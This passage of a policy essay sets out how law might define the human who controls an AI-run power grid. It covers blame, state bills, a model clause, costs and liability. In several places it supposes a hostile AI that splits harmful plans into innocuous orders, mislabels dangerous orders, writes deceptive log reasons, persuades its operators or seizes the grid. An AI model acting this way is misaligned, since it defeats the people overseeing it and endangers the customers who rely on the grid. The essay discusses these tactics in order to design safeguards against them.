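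For people who want human refusal to be a check on AI, whether workers know the reasons for their orders and can safely refuse them probably matters more than who sets the goal. A controller who never sets a goal, but knows what each order will do and can safely say no, is a much bigger obstacle to a hostile AI than one who approves the day's goals each morning and then turns handles without being told why. Refusal may not stop a harmful plan that the AI splits into harmless-looking orders for different substations, because every explanation could be true and every worker could reasonably agree. Somebody would need to see all the orders together, which is a good reason to want at least one human directing the work.

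### Who takes the blame?

The definition also affects what happens to the worker after an accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little power to control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

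In Arizona in 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash had she been watching the road. They also criticised Uber's safety culture.

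The AI-directed worker could be in a worse position than Vasquez, who failed to stop a machine, because the worker would have operated the switch and been recorded reading out the fatal order. If that worker also counts as the operator in law, the firm has one employee who both satisfies the rule and can be blamed.

Operators often get rest periods, training and some protection when they report danger. Workers who only follow an AI's instructions might lose all of these if the definition leaves them out. The law can avoid this by protecting everyone who works a control, whether or not they qualify as the operator.

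The threat of blame may also make workers more obedient. If a town loses power after a worker follows the AI's order, the worker can at least point out that the AI is usually right. A worker who refused the order would have to explain why they thought they knew better, which is very hard if the AI gave no reasons for it. A right to refuse is therefore much less useful unless the law also protects workers who refuse in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

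## What would a definition that closes all three loopholes say?

A definition needs more than a right to refuse, and lawmakers have written very little of the rest. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), warns that AI is spreading through American infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Several governments have responded with laws, bills or advice, but most of these don't specify who the human should be.

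### What governments have proposed so far

Montana nearly required human control of some AI-run critical infrastructure in 2025. The bill, as introduced, would have required a company using AI to control such infrastructure "in whole or in part" to be able to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The company would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI. The bill didn't define human control, so one poorly trained employee with a switch might have been enough to meet the shutdown duty. The fallback plan was more demanding, because running the facility without the AI would have taken competent staff or at least older, simpler software.

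The version that became law, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only a risk management policy. The company writes the policy after it starts using the AI, and a plan it has prepared under federal rules can take the policy's place. The words "human control" no longer appear. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* calls the amendment a softening, which understates the change.

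The act also exempts AI that uses natural language to give people information or recommendations, as long as an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. An AI that talks to workers through earpieces could arguably fit that exemption. The third invented grid firm might then not need even the policy the act otherwise requires.

The act's main purpose is to protect people's right to own and use computers. Government restrictions on that right must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The original bill listed returning infrastructure to human control as one such interest, but the final act lists having a risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, but a Montana regulator who wanted to require human operators would now have a slightly harder case to make.

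Other states have copied the weaker version. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from an association of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, repeats the policy wording, and Virginia's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026) proposed similar policies. The *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a bill that a House committee has approved, exempts AI that can do only preparatory work or carry out decisions "previously made by a human decision maker". A utility could split its AI into one program that drafts switching orders and another that carries them out after someone clicks to approve them. It could then argue that the first program does only preparatory work and the second only carries out a human's decisions. If that reading held, the utility would be exempt even if the human rubber-stamped every order.

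Nine security agencies from seven countries, including America's infrastructure security agency, CISA, gave better advice in December 2025. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) tells companies to limit AI's active control of physical equipment unless a human is in the loop. It warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment, and recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses. But the advice is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how qualified or how close the human must be, or how busy they can be.

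Of the 2026 bills, the first version of California's SB 1011 came closest to a definition because it specified a licensed engineer for engineering decisions. It would also have banned high-risk systems that could act independently. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications reported that public utilities called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems. In Congress, Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a bill under which AI may support but not replace human judgment in the military's most serious decisions. That principle alone would not exclude a rubber stamp, because a person still signs.

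On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account of that month's meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi used the phrase "always under human control". Neither wording identifies which human must have control.

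### A model clause

Most of the parts for a better definition already exist in nuclear, railway, aviation and company law. Assembled for the invented country's grid, they might read:

1. No major switching order takes effect until a qualifying operator has given it. An order is major if, together with other orders in the same hour, it could cut off 1,000 customers or endanger a repair crew.
2. A qualifying operator is a natural person who:
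   - holds a personal licence from the regulator to control this grid;
   - works inside the country, in a place that the regulator's inspectors may enter at any time;
   - supervises no more AI systems, and gives no more major orders per shift, than the licence allows;
   - has enough time to assess each order, and has measurements of the grid that do not pass through the AI;
   - has authority to refuse or delay any order;
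   - can stop the AI from acting on the grid, including on orders it has already sent, with a control that does not run through the AI or its network.
3. A person who is accustomed to follow instructions from an AI, or from anyone who is not a qualifying operator, without assessing them is not a qualifying operator.
4. Nobody may penalise an operator, or a worker who works a switch, for refusing an order in good faith, even if the refusal was a mistake.
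5. The firm must keep enough qualifying operators on duty to run the grid with the AI switched off, and must be able to get one to any major substation within 45 minutes.
6. Automatic devices that respond to a preset condition, such as reclosers, are exempt. An operator may also approve in advance what the AI will do in a particular emergency, naming the switches, for up to a year.
7. The purpose of this law is to prevent accidents and to ensure that the grid cannot run without human cooperation.

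Paragraph 1 requires a person to give each major order. If it only restricted who may give orders, a firm could automate all of them and employ nobody. The American rules for grid and pipeline controllers have this weakness.

The cap on systems follows American drone rules, under which one person may generally fly only one small aircraft at a time unless the regulator grants a waiver. The protection for refusal follows a federal railway rule. Railway workers may challenge an instruction that they believe in good faith would break certain safety rules, and the railway can't make them carry it out until the challenge is resolved.

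The stop control has a precedent in the NRC's requirement that some reactors have a second shutdown system independent of the normal one. The words about orders already sent come from a practical concern in the trade press, stated in the title of Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*. If the AI has queued 40 orders, stopping it from writing another leaves those 40 in the queue.

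| Part of the clause | Nearest existing rule | Is there a real precedent? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal licence | Reactor operators | Yes |
| Inside the country | American train dispatchers; remote drivers under SB 1246 | Yes |
| Cap on systems and orders | Drone pilots | Yes for machines, not for AI orders |
| Enough time | Yearly workload check for pipeline controllers | Partly |
| Measurements that bypass the AI | CISA's advice | Only voluntary |
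| Protected refusal | Railway workers' good-faith challenges | Yes, but only for certain rules |
| Separate stop control | Second shutdown system at some reactors | Yes, but not for stopping an AI |
| Habitual followers don't count | Shadow directors | No |
| Enough staff to run without the AI | Montana's original bill | No, the duty never became law |
| Keeping the grid dependent on people | Citizen crews on American ships | Only loosely |

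Paragraph 3 is the newest part because it disqualifies the person who obeys instructions, whereas the shadow-director test applies to the person who gives them. It can't disqualify everyone who usually agrees with the AI, since careful controllers may do that too. The phrase "without assessing them" therefore matters most, and much of the evidence would come from planted-error tests.

Paragraph 7 loosely resembles American shipping law, which aims for a merchant fleet with trained citizen crews, partly so that the navy can call on them in a war. That law is at least an example of a legislature keeping people in jobs for strategic reasons rather than everyday safety. Economists have criticized the cost of the wider shipping policy for decades.

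### What would each grid firm have to change?

The firm that relies on rubber-stamp approval would need to get its controller a licence, a separate set of measurements and a stop control. It would also have to reduce the controller's workload, which is harder. Suppose 60 of the 600 orders in each shift are major. At six and a half minutes each, they would take six and a half hours, which is tight but possible for one controller. The AI could carry out the other 540 on its own without any loss of oversight, because nobody was checking those orders anyway.

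This firm would probably try to reduce the number of orders that count as major. It could split an order cutting off 1,200 homes into three orders cutting off 400 each, spaced over two and a half hours. It could also warn its controller on which days to expect the planted errors. The regulator would therefore need to classify the orders with its own software and insert the errors itself. The firm's AI should not classify the orders, because a hostile AI could label its worst order as routine.

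The firm with remote operators would have to move the work into the country. This would be a loss at first, because the replacements may be less experienced than its careful controllers abroad. The firm might keep the old controllers as "advisers" and hire licensed locals to issue whatever the advisers recommended. Paragraph 3 covers this, because it applies to instructions from anyone who is not a qualifying operator. If the firm replied that its local staff do assess the advice, the regulator would have to test them, as it would test anyone who works with an AI.

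At the firm with AI-directed workers, the experienced controllers who replaced the original staff would pass the licence exam, but they would not meet paragraph 3 if they kept turning handles whenever the AI told them to. To comply, the firm could give them the reasons for each order and independent measurements to check it against. It could comply more cheaply by putting a qualifying operator in a control room to give the major orders, while the AI directs the people at the switches.

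That second arrangement is lawful under the clause, and reasonable, because somebody qualified would see all the major orders together. But the clause would then depend on the few people in the control room. Substation workers would still be protected if they refused an order, but they would seldom know when to refuse. The firm might also have the AI write the operator's reasons as well as the orders, so that every entry in the log reads "load balancing". To check, an inspector could ask the operator, without the AI present, why they had given a particular order.

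All the firms would need more staff under paragraph 5. California's earlier attempts show how easily lawmakers neglect staffing. AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025), an archived copy of McNerney's infrastructure bill, required only one oversight employee at each state agency. A better approach appeared in a draft of SB 1011, which, according to the California Legislature, would have made utilities show that they had enough staff to review and approve AI. A committee removed that requirement, and the California Legislature cited lower state costs as one benefit of leaving the details to the utilities commission.

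### Would people make the grid worse?

Lobel's point that legislators insist on humans in fields where automation works well applies here. At 60 major orders a shift, the firm gives 65,700 a year. If the AI gets one in 1,000 wrong, that is about 66 bad orders, and it is worth having a controller who catches half of them and so prevents 33. But if the AI gets only one in a million wrong, the same controller prevents one bad order every 30 years. If that controller also wrongly refuses one good order in 10,000, they would block six or seven good orders a year.

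So supporters of the clause should admit that the ordinary safety case for it gets weaker as the AI gets better, and eventually fails. The clause still protects against an AI that behaves well for years and then doesn't, and nobody can calculate the odds of that from its record on ordinary orders. Most wrongful refusals would only cause delay, because the operator can check and then give the order. CISA adds that oversight keeps people in practice for emergencies, which matters to anyone who expects to use the stop control.

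Speed is a narrower problem, because paragraph 6 exempts preset devices and lets operators approve emergency plans beforehand. However, emergencies don't always match the plan, and the AI would then have to wait for approval even if a fire were spreading. A firm could also file pre-approved plans for nearly everything, though the one-year limit and the list of switches would make this tedious.

### What would it cost?

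Suppose the grid serves a million customers and needs six operators on duty, instead of one, to run without the AI. If each round-the-clock post takes five people, the firm would have to hire 25 more. At $150,000 each including overheads, they would cost $3.75 million a year, or $3.75 per customer. Ten two-person crews near the substations would take another 100 people and cost $15 per customer a year, though a utility that already employs repair crews could license some of them.

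Judging by these invented figures, the cost to a grid would be noticeable but not ruinous. Supervision would add to it. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026), an analysis of the amended SB 1011, estimates that writing and enforcing standards would probably cost the state high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which is very little for a state with nearly 40 million people. The planted-error tests would cost more, because engineers would have to keep inventing errors.

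The cost would be harder to justify in industries with many small sites. If a law required six operators for every village water pump, the main result would be exemptions.

### Vague words and exact ones

Lawyers would argue over what "enough time" and "assess" mean. After every blackout, customers would claim that the operator had too little time, and the firm would call an expert to dispute it. Montana's "reasonable amount of time" had the same problem. The best remedy is for the regulator to put numbers in each licence and approve the firm's staffing plan before the AI starts work, as the NRC does with some new reactors. The California Senate Rules Committee thought the utilities commission might have to judge the right level of human review case by case. That would reduce arguments in court, but utilities could then focus their lobbying on a single office.

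Exact rules create the opposite problem, because firms can work around them. A firm could avoid a threshold of 1,000 customers by issuing orders that affect 999, or avoid a cap on "AI systems" per operator by merging five systems and calling them one. Exact definitions of the technology also tend to become outdated. Loose definitions can cover too much. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1011's definition of an AI model would include power plant control systems and other technology that utilities have used for decades.

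Tax authorities have long faced this problem. British tax law has thousands of precise rules, and since 2013 it has also had a general rule that lets the authorities cancel the benefit of an abusive scheme even if it complies with the precise ones. A grid law could similarly use its numbers as a minimum and let the regulator reject any arrangement whose main purpose was to avoid having a person decide. Firms would challenge those rejections in court, so discouraging redesign would mean accepting some litigation.

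### What if the AI persuades the operator?

Even if every part of the clause is satisfied, the operator could still give a disastrous order because the AI argued for it persuasively. Having a licence and a protected job doesn't make someone hard to fool. An AI that has worked with the same person for three years may also have learned which arguments convince them.

The law could forbid the AI to converse with operators and require it to send orders in a fixed format with no free text. But operators need to know what an order is for, and if the AI can't explain, they have to work it out alone. A separate simulator, built without the AI, would be a better source of reasons, because it would show which homes lose power and which lines come close to their limits. The operator could also phone the substation and ask someone to read a meter. For the most dangerous orders, the law could add the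 two-person rule from Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act.

None of this works against a harmful plan that the AI has split into harmless-looking orders, perhaps at several companies. The law has no good answer to that problem. At least an AI that must repeatedly persuade licensed people with independent instruments in front of them is more likely to be exposed than one that needs nobody.

### Making the firm responsible instead

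Some of these difficulties come from defining the human at all. A legislature could skip the definition, make the firm pay for any harm its AI causes, and let the firm decide how many people it needs. Nobody would gain from a rubber stamp, because a signature would no longer protect the firm. The firm knows its equipment better than a regulator does, and it could drop human review where it made things worse. This is probably the better approach for ordinary blackouts.

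Holding a firm liable works only if the firm can pay. California courts can make a utility pay for fires its equipment starts even if the utility was not careless. Pacific Gas and Electric still had enough disastrous fires that it sought bankruptcy protection in January 2019, facing claims it thought might exceed $30 billion. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so beyond that point a worse disaster costs its shareholders nothing extra. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers limit their cover too.

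Liability also applies only after the harm is done, which is too late if an AI has taken control of the grid. By then there might be no court able to award damages. Risk management policies of the kind Montana now requires come earlier, but the firm writes its own policy and can state in it that no human is necessary.

Another approach puts the duty on the companies that build AI. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security Department could order developers to do so. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that California's governor has revived a similar idea he vetoed in 2024. A switch at the developer doesn't depend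 on how alert a controller is. But it may not reach a model that a utility has downloaded and runs on its own computers. Even if it does, a government would hesitate to use it unless utilities had kept enough operators to manage without the AI.

Independent assessors could do part of this work. Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks* reports that the governor signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI systems. Assessors of this kind could write the planted errors and interview the operators. They would have to be chosen by someone other than the utility, because an assessor who depends on the utility for next year's contract has much the same reason to approve everything as the controller has.

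A bolder version would have an independent body employ the qualifying operators instead of the firm. Airlines don't employ the air traffic controllers who tell their pilots when to land, and in much of the United States non-profit bodies that own no power lines run the high-voltage grid. Under this arrangement, a utility could not cut operators' shifts for refusing orders and would save no wages by replacing them. The independent body would have less reason to look for the cheapest person who fits the definition, but it would still need the definition because it would have its own budget pressures and might buy the same AI.
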